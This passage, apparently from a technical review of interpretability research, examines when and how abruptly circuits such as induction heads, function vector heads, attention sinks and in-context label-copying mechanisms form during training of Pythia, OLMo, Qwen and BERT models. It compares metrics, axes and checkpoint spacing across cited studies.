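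Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested a more direct way to encourage induction heads. They trained models with 130 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters on the Pile, and added snippets made of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens again. At first, they inserted a snippet before half of the natural samples, and they gradually reduced this share to zero by the end of training. All models of the same size used the same amount of compute.

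The snippets increased induction-head activity, but they did not consistently improve the models' ability to learn from examples in the prompt. On simple tasks such as capitalising a word or naming the next item in a series, the 1-billion-parameter model did best when it had trained only on natural text. The models with snippets also had higher perplexity, and they depended less on their strongest induction heads:

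| Parameters | Perplexity, natural text only | Perplexity, with snippets | Change in task score without the strongest induction heads, natural text only | Same change, with snippets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 21.8 | 25.8 | −22.6% | −4.9% |
| 500 million | 16.0 | 17.9 | −14.6% | −10.3% |
| 1 billion | 14.1 | 14.9 | −19.5% | −14.5% |

Sabry and Belz conclude that the snippets produced heads that score well on induction tests but matter less to what the model does. They also raise the possibility that these models have more spare heads that can take over when researchers remove the strongest ones. The differences are noisy. Removing random heads from the models trained only on natural text changed their task scores by −4% to +17%.

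The snippets replaced natural text, which may be a simpler explanation for the higher perplexity. Chen and colleagues added a smaller amount of repetitive text for a short period and found no lasting harm to language modelling or factual knowledge.

Snippets that repeated the tokens in reverse order produced almost no heads that copy in reverse, so adding many examples of a pattern to the training text is not always enough to make a model form a matching head.

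Sabry and Belz describe induction heads in the two smaller models as emerging earlier, by which they mean that the heads are about two or three layers earlier in the finished model. They did not measure heads at intermediate checkpoints, so their experiment does not show whether the snippets made induction heads form sooner in training.

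## Judging whether formation is abrupt or gradual

The first strong induction heads in Pythia form in less than 1% of the training run. Whether that counts as abrupt depends on the horizontal axis, the measure and the checkpoint spacing. Much of the disagreement over whether formation is abrupt or gradual comes from comparing different quantities.

### Four meanings of "abrupt"

Suppose a Pythia model's score rises steadily between 2 and 4 billion training tokens and is flat before and after. The table shows whether this rise counts as abrupt under each of four meanings of the word.

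| Meaning of "abrupt" | Does it apply? |
|---|---|
| Short relative to the whole run | Yes, the rise takes 0.7% of training |
| Steep on a logarithmic axis | Only moderately, because the rise takes a full doubling of the token count, one of about 17 between step 1 and the end |
| A jump between neighbouring checkpoints | Yes, the rise is 5% complete at step 1,000 and finished by step 2,000 |
| A discontinuity in the weights | No, the rise takes about 950 steps |

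In the longer run of OLMo 2 1B, the same rise would take only 0.05% of training. On a logarithmic axis, the steepness of a rise does not depend on the length of the run, but early training is stretched out. A rise from 75 to 150 billion tokens takes a quarter of Pythia's run, yet on that axis it looks as steep as the rise from 2 to 4 billion.

A literal discontinuity in the weights never happens, because each training step moves them only slightly. A more useful question is whether progress is very slow for a long time and then speeds up. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, locate the moment when it speeds up most:

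break point = the t that maximises [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

Here f is the measure, t is the training step and Δ is a fixed number of steps. The formula compares the change just after t with the change just before it. It can identify when a break occurred, but it can't establish that there was one, because even a smooth curve has a point where it accelerates most.

A simple measure of steepness is the token count at which a score has completed 90% of its rise divided by the count at which it has completed 10%. In the table, this ratio is 3.8 ÷ 2.2, or about 1.7. If no checkpoint falls between the two points, the ratio is only an upper limit.

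### How the measure changes the shape

The same improvement can look steady in logits and sudden in probabilities. Suppose a model chooses between two answers that share all the probability, and the logit difference d rises at an even pace from −4 to 4. The probability difference is then tanh(d/2), an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1:

| Time elapsed | Logit difference | Probability difference | Right answer ranks first |
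|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −4 | −0.96 | No |
| 25% | −2 | −0.76 | No |
| 37.5% | −1 | −0.46 | No |
| 62.5% | 1 | 0.46 | Yes |
| 75% | 2 | 0.76 | Yes |
| 100% | 4 | 0.96 | Yes |

The middle quarter of the period accounts for 48% of the change in probability difference, and the first quarter for only 10%. Accuracy on this prompt changes all at once, when d passes zero.

In real tasks, other tokens take some of the probability, which adds a second distortion:

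probability difference = S × tanh(d/2)

S is the total probability of the right and wrong answers together, and d is now the logarithm of the ratio of the right answers' total probability to the wrong answers' total probability. Suppose a model learns that a verb should follow "The keys on the cabinet", so that S rises from 0.02 to 0.2 while d stays at 2. The probability difference rises tenfold, from 0.015 to 0.15, although the probability of "are" relative to "is" hasn't changed.

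Tigges and colleagues plotted their learning curves in logit differences for IOI and in probability differences for greater-than and subject-verb agreement. If the greater-than curve looks steeper than the IOI curve, the difference in scale could be the reason. The log ratio d also works when a task has several right answers, so rescoring greater-than and agreement with it would make the three curves easier to compare.

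The choice of metric can also hide a change. At its low point on IOI, the 160-million-parameter Pythia model gave the repeated name a probability of 2.4% and the correct name 1.2%. The logit difference of −0.69 shows a clear preference for the repeated name, but the probability difference is only −0.012.

### Sharp changes inside a smooth average

Averaging can make sudden changes look gradual. If a model learns a thousand skills, each in a moment but all at different times, its average loss falls smoothly. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method called POLCA to find such hidden steps. It splits the change in loss between two checkpoints by training example and by direction of movement in the space of weights:

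change in loss on example x along direction b ≈ ⟨b, ∇L(x)⟩ × ⟨b, θ′ − θ⟩ + a correction for curvature

The first factor is how steeply the loss on x changes along b, and the second is how far the weights moved along b between θ and θ′. The researchers chose directions along which the loss curved strongly at some checkpoint, then grouped examples whose loss changed at similar times.

One test of POLCA used a small model trained to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the examples by their ordinary loss curves separated them by digit position. Grouping them by POLCA also picked out the skill of carrying a digit, which the ordinary curves hid. A search over many directions could turn up some sharp changes by chance, so the match with a known skill is the most convincing part of the result.

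The same caution applies to circuits, because Tigges and colleagues add up the scores of all heads of one type. The total could rise gradually even if each head formed quickly, as long as the heads formed at different times.

### A plateau before the induction circuit

In ordinary language models, the bump in the loss curve during the phase change is good evidence that formation is abrupt. The loss has no threshold that could make a gradual change look sudden, and it averages over all kinds of text, so predictions must improve in many places at about the same time for the curve to bend visibly.

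Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, reproduced a sudden improvement in a much simpler setting. They generated each training sequence from its own Markov chain, a random process in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. There were usually two or three symbols. Every sequence had new transition probabilities, so the model had to estimate them from the sequence itself. The best estimate of the probability that symbol j follows symbol i is approximately:

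(cᵢⱼ + 1) ÷ (Nᵢ + k)

cᵢⱼ is the number of times j has followed i so far, Nᵢ is the number of times any symbol has followed i, and k is the number of different symbols. If there are two symbols and B has followed A three times out of four, the estimate is 4/6, or 0.67. A model can compute this with a variant of the induction head that attends to every symbol that followed an earlier copy of the current one.

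Two-layer transformers went through three stages. At first they gave all symbols the same probability. They soon learned to predict from how often each symbol had occurred in the sequence, and their loss then barely improved for a long time. Finally the loss dropped quickly as they began to use the transitions between symbols. One-layer models never showed this final drop. A continuous measure of how far the two-layer model's probabilities were from those of each strategy showed the same three stages.

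The intermediate strategy seems to delay the final one. When Edelman and colleagues trained models on chains where symbol frequencies carried no useful information, the models learned the transitions much faster and without a long plateau, even when tested on the original chains. A sudden improvement can therefore partly reflect how long a simpler solution delayed it.

To explain the delay, the paper analyses a simplified two-layer model. The first training update pushes the second layer towards matching identical symbols, but gives the first layer no useful signal about attending one position back. That signal appears only with the second update, after the second layer has begun to improve. The full transformers also showed some internal change before the loss fell. Shortly before the final drop, the first layer started to favour attending an odd number of positions back.

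### How smooth learning produces a sudden change

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* offers a more general mechanism. If a circuit works only when several parts are in place, each part gets little training signal while the others are weak. A simple version has three numbers, a, b and c, whose product should equal 1. With loss ½(1 − abc)², training changes a at a rate proportional to:

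bc × (1 − abc)

If all three numbers start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01, so they barely change at first. By the time all three reach 0.5, the rate is 0.22, about 22 times as fast. This produces a plateau followed by rapid improvement, even though all three numbers change continuously. If b and c are 1 from the beginning and only a starts at 0.1, the rate for a starts at 0.9 and falls steadily as a approaches 1, with no plateau.

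The paper tests this idea on two-layer transformers without MLPs. Each sequence contains two labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a third image for the model to label. The third character matches one of the first two, and the labels change at random between sequences. The models first levelled off at 50% accuracy, choosing between the two labels in the sequence instead of all five possible ones. Accuracy then rose rapidly to 99.99%.

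To find the parts responsible, the researchers used clamping, which fixes one part of the computation in its finished form from the start of training. They did this in a network with a single active second-layer head:

| Part in finished form from the start | How the loss falls |
|---|---|
| None | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
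| The whole first-layer operation | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label to the output | Small plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| First-layer operation and copying | Close to a smooth fall |
| Everything except copying | Smooth fall without a plateau |

The results suggest that the circuit has three parts: the first-layer operation, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the answer. The model learned each part fairly smoothly when it already had the other two, and the sudden change appeared when it had to learn them together. Copying mattered more than earlier accounts had assumed. The model learned matching more slowly when there were more kinds of character and copying more slowly when there were more possible labels, and either change delayed the drop in loss.

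This account reconciles much of the evidence because it allows the weights to change gradually while the behaviour improves suddenly. However, the experiment used a small artificial task, and language models also learn from text where partial solutions improve prediction. The account's best support in language models is Olsson and colleagues' finding that induction forms earlier when a model does not need to build a separate previous-token head.

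### Syntax in masked language models

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues had already described an abrupt sequence of this kind in BERT, a masked language model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. Some of BERT's heads attend to a word's grammatical partners, such as the verb of an object. The researchers measured how often these heads identify the right partner and compared this with the model's accuracy on BLiMP's sentence pairs, which test grammar.

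In three runs with different seeds, the loss dropped steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000, which is 0.6 of a doubling in training steps. The grammatical attention pattern appeared at the start of the drop, and accuracy on the sentence pairs began to rise afterwards. When the researchers penalised this pattern throughout training, the model did not develop the more complex grammatical abilities, so the pattern was necessary for them.

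They also checked whether the breaks came from the choice of measure or axis. Earlier work by Schaeffer and colleagues had traced many apparently sudden abilities to measures with a threshold, such as accuracy. In BERT, the breaks remained with continuous measures, and also when the horizontal axis showed the overall size of the weights instead of the number of training steps.

Here, too, an early strategy competed with another. Penalising the attention pattern made a different improvement in the loss happen earlier, at about step 6,000. Models penalised only for the first 3,000 steps performed better at step 100,000 than models trained normally, although the advantage faded with longer training.

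### Evidence for gradual build-up

Some of the evidence for gradual formation concerns what causes a circuit to form rather than how abruptly it forms. Chen, Luo and Pan describe the formation of induction heads as steady accumulation because the most helpful training samples were spread evenly over the period. But the heads' scores rose steeply, so the change itself was not gradual. The two findings are consistent if ordinary text slowly improves parts that only work together.

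Changes inside a head before it starts to work are more direct evidence. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* reports such changes in ten induction heads across three models, using the participation ratio, a measure of how varied a head's output is. The ratio rose one or two measured checkpoints before the head passed the induction threshold. For the previous-token heads, it rose at the same checkpoint. A more varied output could reflect some other function, though, so the early rise may not be a first stage of induction.

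Steepness also varies with the training conditions. Aoyama and colleagues found that the prefix-matching score of induction heads rose more steeply with longer contexts and more repetition. Tigges and colleagues found that copy suppression heads emerged at different speeds in models of different sizes. This variation fits a process that accelerates more in some conditions than in others, rather than an all-or-nothing event. The copy suppression result is weaker evidence because each curve is a normalised total, so a slow rise could come from several heads forming one after another.

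#### Arithmetic in Pythia 6.9B

The clearest example of gradual build-up is a mechanism with many small, separate parts. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) studied how language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and found that individual MLP neurons follow simple rules. For example, one neuron responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. No single neuron determines the answer, but together they usually favour the right one.

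The share of the final rule-following neurons already present grew gradually in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, based on checkpoints every 10,000 steps from step 23,000 to the end of training. At each checkpoint, the rule-following neurons that would remain until the end accounted on average for 79% of the contribution of all rule-following neurons present at that point. Switching off 25 of the relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every checkpoint, so there was no sign of a different early mechanism that the rules later replaced.

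Step 23,000, or 48 billion tokens, is the first checkpoint in the study with good arithmetic performance. The results therefore show how the mechanism grew after the model could do arithmetic, but not how suddenly the ability appeared.

Arithmetic circuits may form more gradually than induction circuits because of how their parts combine. Each arithmetic neuron adds a little to the right answer even without the others, so the contributions can build up one at a time. An induction head depends on having both something to match and a way to copy the result. If this explanation is right, circuits whose parts add up should form more gradually than circuits whose parts depend on each other, but nobody has tested this across a range of circuits.

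#### Features that begin together and peak apart

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, followed thousands of features in Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Like Bayazit and colleagues, they used crosscoders, which they applied to 32 checkpoints, including all 20 before step 10,000. They measured a feature's strength at each checkpoint by the length of the vector that the crosscoder uses to write the feature into the model's activations. To check this measure, they trained classifiers to detect features from the activations. The classifiers made fewer errors when the vectors were longer (average correlation −0.87).

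Most features that were absent at the start began to form around step 1,000. Some reached full strength quickly and others slowly, so abrupt and gradual formation occurred in the same model. The directions that represent features also changed around step 1,000, so much that those before and after were almost unrelated, and then rotated slowly. The neighbouring checkpoints are steps 512 and 2,000, so this change could have been brief or could have lasted most of the interval between them, which is nearly two doublings of the step count.

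In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which respond to a repeated token and help predict what followed it before, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000 (21 to 210 billion tokens). Induction heads in Pythia form much earlier. The heads may first provide a general copying rule, and the model may then keep developing more specific features that use it. The study may also have missed earlier features, because it examined only one layer of this model and identified features with simple rules.

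### Attention sinks as a test case

Attention sinks show how much the definition of a circuit can affect whether its formation looks abrupt or gradual. A sink is a head that directs a large part of its attention to the first token, whatever that token is. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* counts a head as a sink if its selectivity for the first token is at least 30 and higher than for any other target. With 256 tokens of context, a selectivity of 30 means that roughly 11% of the head's attention goes to the first token.

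| Tokens (billions) | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10.9% | – | – |
| 21–23 | 29.7% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| 80 | 46.1% | – | – |
| 105–117 | – | 7.4% | 42.2% |
| 264 | – | 70.3% | – |
| 300 | 57.8% | – | – |
| 419 | – | – | 50.8% |
| 839 | – | – | 69.9% |
| End of training | 57.8% | 80.9% | 75.8% |

The preprint describes the increase in OLMo 1B as a sharp phase transition and those in Pythia 1B and OLMoE as gradual ramps. The next table gives the rate of each model's largest rise between two reported values, in percentage points on three different axes.

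| Model | Interval (billion tokens) | Per billion tokens | Per 1% of the run | Per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6.3–21.0 | 1.3 | 3.8 | 11 |
| OLMo 1B | 117–264 | 0.4 | 13 | 54 |
| OLMoE | 21–105 | 0.5 | 24 | 17 |

Each axis makes a different model look the most abrupt. The rise is fastest per token in Pythia 1B, relative to the length of the training run in OLMoE, and per doubling of tokens in OLMo 1B. The preprint's conclusion holds on the logarithmic axis, where OLMo 1B's rise is at least three times as steep as any other in this table.

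The two OLMo checkpoints are 70,000 steps apart, nearly half the length of Pythia's entire run, and the study did not select any of the checkpoints between them. The increase could have taken a few hundred steps or most of that interval. The threshold could also make the increase look more abrupt, because many heads that slowly increase their attention to the first token would cross it at about the same time if they started at similar levels. Plotting the average attention to the first token at more checkpoints would distinguish these possibilities.

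Pythia's smooth curve is a total across layers, and one of those layers changed abruptly. In layer 4, none of the eight heads were sinks at 6.3 billion tokens, and seven were by 21 billion. Other layers changed more slowly, and the first four (layers 0–3) never developed any sinks.

The preprint attributes the different shapes in OLMo 1B and OLMoE to their architectures, since it lists the same training text for both. But OLMoE was also trained on twice as many tokens per step, and there is only one run of each model. Sinks form later than the induction circuit in both models, so even a sharp rise in sinks would not be evidence that induction heads form abruptly.

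### Verdicts for the four circuits

| Circuit | Short relative to Pythia's run? | Steep on a logarithmic axis? |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | Yes | Yes, most of the rise takes about one doubling or less |
| IOI | Yes, for the first recovery in behaviour | Some heads change quickly, but the stages are spread out |
| Greater-than | Yes, for the first rise in behaviour | No verdict possible |
| Subject-verb agreement | Yes, for accuracy | No, the rise takes up to five doublings |

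**Induction** is the strongest candidate for abrupt formation. In Pythia 1B, the first strong head forms between steps 512 and 1,000, but the saved checkpoints are too sparse to show the shape of the curve between those steps. Chen, Luo and Pan saved denser checkpoints for their 14-million-parameter model. Its main rise, from step 1,200 to step 2,000, is continuous but takes only 0.6% of a full Pythia run and 0.7 of a doubling of the step count.

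Induction appears abruptly, but the set of heads that performs it takes much longer to settle. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* reports that at 6.3 billion tokens, L5.H7 in Pythia 1B had a selectivity of 164, almost as strong as the leading head, but it had fallen to around 50 by the end of training. L7.H0, which was not an induction head at first, reached 113. The initial and final sets of heads overlap by only a third.

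The **IOI** circuit forms in stages. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, the main copy suppression head attends to the repeated name within 1,000 steps, but most of its effect on that name's score comes later. In Dahiya's run with denser checkpoints, the stages from harmful copying (step 1,800) to reliable suppression (step 6,000) span 1.7 doublings of the step count, or about 3% of a standard Pythia run. This spread is probably real, because the logit difference does not add the artificial steepness of a probability scale. The step at which all the parts first worked together is still unknown, so the complete circuit can't be judged abrupt or gradual.

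It is unclear how steeply behaviour improves on **greater-than**, because the published curves use probability differences and few checkpoints cover the first rise. Judging whether the circuit forms abruptly or gradually would also require a test for the MLPs that compare the years.

Subject-verb agreement is the clearest example of why the axis matters. Bayazit and colleagues found that Pythia 1B's accuracy rose between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. This rise looks abrupt on a linear axis because it takes only 1.3% of the run, but more gradual on a logarithmic axis because the token count increases 31-fold. The accuracy is an average over several kinds of agreement, and some of them may have improved suddenly at different times.

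The features behind subject-verb agreement also seem to develop in stages. For sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", Ge and colleagues found that features for plural nouns appeared before features that recognise the phrase between the noun and the verb. Three of these later features each contributed the most at different points in training. These results don't show whether the circuit connecting the features forms abruptly or gradually.

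## Circuits that form later, where size and training data matter more

Induction heads form within the first few billion tokens in Pythia models of very different sizes. Circuits that use a prompt's examples and definitions in more complicated ways form tens or hundreds of billions of tokens later, and some models finish training without them. Whether and when most of these circuits form also depends more on model size and training data.

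### Function vector heads in Pythia

A model that reads "hot: cold, big: small, wet:" can infer that it should give opposites. Function vector (FV) heads carry a summary of the inferred task to the end of the prompt. Adding this summary to the model's activations often lets it perform the task on a prompt without useful examples.

To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, gave models ten examples with shuffled answers, so that the prompt no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts for that task:

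FV score = p(right answer with the replacement) − p(right answer without it)

They averaged the score over 37 tasks and followed the top 2% of heads at eight checkpoints in seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

In all seven models, induction heads emerged around step 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens) and FV heads around step 16,000 (34 billion tokens). Induction scores rose sharply and then levelled off or fell slightly, whereas FV scores kept growing until the end of training. Both dates are rough because there were so few checkpoints. FV scores were also only starting a slow rise at step 16,000, so defining emergence as reaching half the final score could give a much later date for FV heads.

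A circuit can therefore form late without its timing depending much on model size. The smallest model is a partial exception, because its FV scores stayed very low. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that 70 million parameters may be too few for FV heads to emerge. Among the larger models, the strength of FV heads did not consistently increase with parameter count. The models with 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters had the highest maximum scores, possibly because their individual heads are large for models of their size.

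FV heads also complicate what we can infer about in-context learning from the phase change. In fully trained models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads with low FV scores reduced accuracy on tasks with examples in the prompt about as little as removing random heads did. Removing FV heads that were not also strong induction heads reduced it considerably. For the in-context learning score that Olsson and colleagues used, induction heads mattered more than FV heads in models above 345 million parameters. The phase change therefore marks when models get better at using earlier text, which is not the same as learning a task from examples.

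Even so, accuracy on tasks with examples began to improve around step 1,000, long before FV heads emerged. Induction heads may have supported this early improvement, but testing that would require removing them at early checkpoints.

### Whether induction heads turn into FV heads

Many of the strongest function vector (FV) heads began as induction heads. Early in training, their induction scores were comparable to those of heads that remained induction heads, but these scores later fell as their FV scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no FV heads that became induction heads, since heads that ended training as induction heads had low FV scores throughout.

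They propose two explanations. Induction may be a simple early version of the FV mechanism, which the head stops using once the better mechanism develops. Alternatively, the head may perform both functions, and its induction score may fall only because its attention is now split between the two.

The first explanation does not account for the FV heads that never had high induction scores. The second does not easily explain why removing FV heads with little induction activity does so much damage. Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether FV heads still develop.

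A falling induction score is weak evidence that a head is becoming a function vector (FV) head, because the score can fall for other reasons. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* reports that some induction heads become attention sinks and stop contributing to induction. Others become duplicate-token heads, which no longer pass the test for induction heads but still contribute to induction.

### A label-copying circuit in OLMo-2

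The OLMo models are well suited to studying when later circuits form because their training runs continue for trillions of tokens, but they have few checkpoints from the period when induction heads form.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how models learn arbitrary labels from a prompt. For example, a prompt might label sentences about food "foo" and film reviews "bar", then ask for the label of a new sentence about food. They worked out the circuit in three finished models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. In Qwen3-4B, it has four main parts:

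- About 20 writer heads copy the class of each sentence, such as "food", into the vector at its label.
- About 90 reader heads compare the class of the new sentence with these stored classes and copy the matching labels.
- A gate signals whether any label has occurred twice. If none has, the readers attend mostly to the start of the prompt and favour no label.
- About two dozen brake heads lower the score of the most recent label.

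Gao and Gao tested six checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B and five of OLMo-2 7B to find out when these abilities appear. Each prompt had four examples. Half of the prompts used two labels twice each, and the other half used four different labels.

| Behaviour | OLMo-2 1B | OLMo-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Copies a repeated label | By 21 billion tokens | By 42 billion |
| Withholds a label when none repeats | Between 315 and 839 billion | Largely by 42 billion |
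| Prefers the label that matches the class | Never, in 4 trillion | By 630 billion |

Both models could already copy at the first checkpoint tested, so we know only that copying formed by then. Withholding formed earlier in the 7B model, which gave a label on 17% of the prompts without repeats at 42 billion tokens. The 1B model still gave one on 60% at 315 billion tokens and on 13% at 839 billion. The 7B model therefore needed at most about an eighth as much text.

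The 7B model trains on twice as many tokens per step. Induction heads need more total tokens to form when there are more tokens per step. If the same is true of withholding, this difference cannot explain the 7B model's lead.

The evidence for retrieval by class is weaker. At 630 billion tokens, the 7B model chose the right label on 20 of 30 prompts (67%), which is only just distinguishable from guessing between two labels. But its average preference for the right label was still positive at the end of training, while the 1B model's was negative at every checkpoint.

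These dates mostly mark when a behaviour appears, and similar behaviour can have different causes. When the duplicate-token heads were removed from the trained 1B model, it labelled 73% of prompts without repeats, up from 17%. Removing these heads had the opposite effect in Qwen3-4B and the trained OLMo-2 7B, so the 1B model may withhold labels by a different mechanism.

Withholding may also depend on attention sinks forming first, because the readers need somewhere else to attend. In the older OLMo 1B, most sinks formed between 117 and 264 billion tokens, shortly before the period when OLMo-2 1B began to withhold labels. This order fits the explanation, but the timings come from two different models.

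### The same parts in smaller and larger Qwen models

Size alone does not explain why OLMo-2 1B fails to retrieve labels by class. Gao and Gao found readers, brakes and a working gate in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, which shows that a model smaller than OLMo-2 1B can form the circuit. However, the Qwen models differ from OLMo-2 in many ways besides size, and Gao and Gao searched for readers using twelve examples per prompt instead of four.

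In the Qwen3 family, size mainly changes how strong the parts are. One test swapped meaningful labels, so that sentences about animals were labeled "food" and vice versa. A positive margin in the last column means the model followed the examples more than the usual meanings of the words. All effects are in nats.

| Parameters | Loss of margin from removing readers (summed over heads) | Hold of the brakes on word meaning | Margin with swapped labels |
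|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.1 | 1.7 | −0.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 2.6 | 2.1 | 0.14 |
| 4 billion | 4.7 | 3.6 | 0.35 |
| 8 billion | 5.9 | 4.0 | 1.05 |

An ability can therefore seem to appear only in large models even though small ones contain the same kinds of components. Someone who used this behaviour to date the circuit would conclude that the 0.6-billion-parameter model never formed it. However, the comparison covers only fully trained models, so it does not show when the components formed at each size.

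Pythia adds little here. The 1.4-billion model was at chance on the label task at all six checkpoints that Gao and Gao tested.

### Combining two definitions from a prompt

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a task that separates copying an example from applying definitions. Suppose a prompt defines the ending "-il" as "small", "-or" as "big", "-um" as "one" and "-nak" as "many". It gives examples of "small one", "small many" and "big one", then asks for "big many" with the new word "wug". The right answer is "wug-or-nak". A model that copies the endings of the closest example, "zud-or-um", will answer "wug-or-um". The words and endings change in every prompt, so the model cannot rely on memory.

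The researchers scored all four combinations of endings. Accuracy is the share of prompts where the correct combination has the highest probability, so chance is 25%. They also tested whether the model could write the correct form without being given candidates.

To find out what controls the answer, they blocked the model's attention from the answer position to one part of the prompt at a time. They measured how this changed m, the log-probability of the right form minus that of the copied form:

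D = |change in m without the copied ending| − |change in m without the requested word|

In the example, the copied ending is "-um" and the requested word is "many". D is positive when the closest example influences the answer more than the question does, and negative when the question has more influence.

The next table gives dates in billions of tokens. They come from smooth curves fitted to the checkpoint scores, except for the change in D.

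| Event | OLMo-2 7B | OLMo-2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| First ending right on 70% of single-ending prompts | 76 | 34 |
| Writes half of the combinations shown in the prompt | 224 | 174 |
| Second ending right on 70% of single-ending prompts | 338 | 245 |
| The question gains more influence than the example | 336–630 | 168–336, then reversed until 630–839 |
| Accuracy on the missing combination passes chance | 1,464 | 1,825 |
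| Writes the missing combination on 15% of prompts | 3,586 | 8,400, extrapolated beyond the end of training |

The 7B model could handle each ending separately by about 340 billion tokens, but it needed more than a trillion further tokens to combine them better than chance. On a second set of prompts, this happened even later, at 1,790 billion tokens. For much of this time, someone tracking only accuracy would have seen no sign of change, although the question had already become more important than the example.

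The 13B model learned the separate endings sooner than the 7B model but did not combine them sooner. The 7B model passed chance between 1,270 and 1,675 billion tokens, and the 13B model between 1,480 and 2,307 billion (overlapping 95% intervals).

Changing the prompt format affects these dates more than going from 7 to 13 billion parameters does. When the prompt used short codes instead of made-up words and endings, OLMo-2 7B rose above chance after 143 billion tokens, about a tenth as many as with the original format. With the codes, it also learned to produce missing combinations before it could reliably reproduce those in the prompt, so the order in the table does not hold for both formats.

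Yang and colleagues did not isolate a circuit for the task. The heads that favoured the right answer overtook those that favoured copying between 336 and 630 billion tokens, but this crossover moved to 1.68 trillion tokens when the researchers swapped the prompts used to select the heads with those used to measure them. No set of five heads accounted for at least half of the effect of blocking the relevant part of the prompt both before and after the swap.

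Induction heads seem to be one obstacle. In the finished 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, Yang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 16 strongest induction heads at the answer position with outputs from other prompts. When given the correct beginning of the word, the model then chose the right next ending on 49% of prompts, up from 18%. It still wrote the whole missing form on only 11%, so removing the tendency to copy was not enough to produce the new ability.

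### Size within a family and between families

Most of the models Yang and colleagues tested never learned the task. Of the 17 training runs they followed, seven ended above chance. In a separate screen of 16 released models, only four ranked the right form first on at least half of the prompts, and 11 did not do clearly better than chance.

The study describes the difference between copying and combining as not a size effect, because Pythia 12B copies while the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B combines the definitions. But size does matter within three of the families:

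| Family | Share of prompts where the right form ranks first, by parameter count |
|---|---|
| Pythia | 410 million: 3%; 1.4 billion: 5%; 2.8 billion: 12%; 6.9 billion: 3%; 12 billion: 7% |
| OLMo-2 | 1 billion: 11%; 7 billion: 69%; 13 billion: 79% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion: 1%; 1.5 billion: 17%; 3 billion: 83%; 7 billion: 95% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion: 34%; 1.7 billion: 86%; 4 billion: 99%; 8 billion: 100% |

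Pythia may show no effect of size because training ended too early for all its models, at 300 billion tokens. In OLMo-2 7B, the question gained more influence than the example only after that point. Early in training, Pythia 1.4B was the faster of the two, reliably beginning its answers with the new word after about 4 billion tokens, while OLMo-2 7B needed 11 billion.

However, training on more text does not guarantee that a model will learn the task. OLMo-2 1B did not learn it in about 4 trillion tokens, nor did OLMoE in 5 trillion. Comma v0.1, a 7-billion-parameter model, began scoring above chance after about 660 billion tokens. The number of tokens a model needs for this ability evidently depends on its training recipe as well as its size.

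### Late changes of data

Developers often change the data near the end of pretraining. OLMo-2 1B trains on about 4 trillion tokens in its main stage and then on about 51 billion tokens of selected data, while the learning rate falls. Li and Subramani measured accuracy and circuits before and after this final stage:

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 2% | 37% |
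| ARC Easy (school science) | 27% | 60% |
| CopyColors (multiple choice, with the answer in the prompt) | 38% | 98% |

So a stage with little more than 1% as many tokens as the main one changed the scores more than most of the preceding training did. Li and Subramani think the likely cause is the selected data, which emphasises material related to such tests. The falling learning rate could also have contributed. The gain on ARC Easy may partly reflect better handling of multiple-choice questions, since CopyColors, which requires no knowledge of science, improved even more.

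The evidence about the circuits is less clear. Li and Subramani found a separate circuit for each example and calculated what share of its components recurred in at least 95% of examples. This share was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44% to 67% depending on the task, and most of the later decline came between 76 and 399 billion tokens. During the final stage, it rose to 30% to 33% for CopyColors but fell to 7% for IOI.

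After the final stage, removing a large version of the CopyColors circuit reduced accuracy from 93–98% to 28–30%. Removing the same number of random components reduced it to 38–63%, so only part of the damage was specific to the circuit. For a smaller version of the circuit, removing random components did just as much damage. The study therefore does not establish that a new CopyColors circuit formed in the final stage. The model may instead have started to use existing components more effectively.

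The IOI circuit changed in the opposite way. From 9 billion tokens to the end of the main stage, removing a large version of it reduced the model's accuracy by 50% to 70% more than removing random components did. After the final stage, this difference was only 9% to 13%. A change of data can affect a circuit trillions of tokens after it forms, so we can't infer much about how the released model performs the task from when the circuit first formed.

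OLMo-2 7B also improved after a late change in its training data. Yang and colleagues found that, on the task with two definitions, the share of prompts where the right form ranked first rose from 53% to 64% within 5 billion tokens of the final stage. They could not separate the effect of the new data mixture from the effect of further training.

### What separates early circuits from late ones

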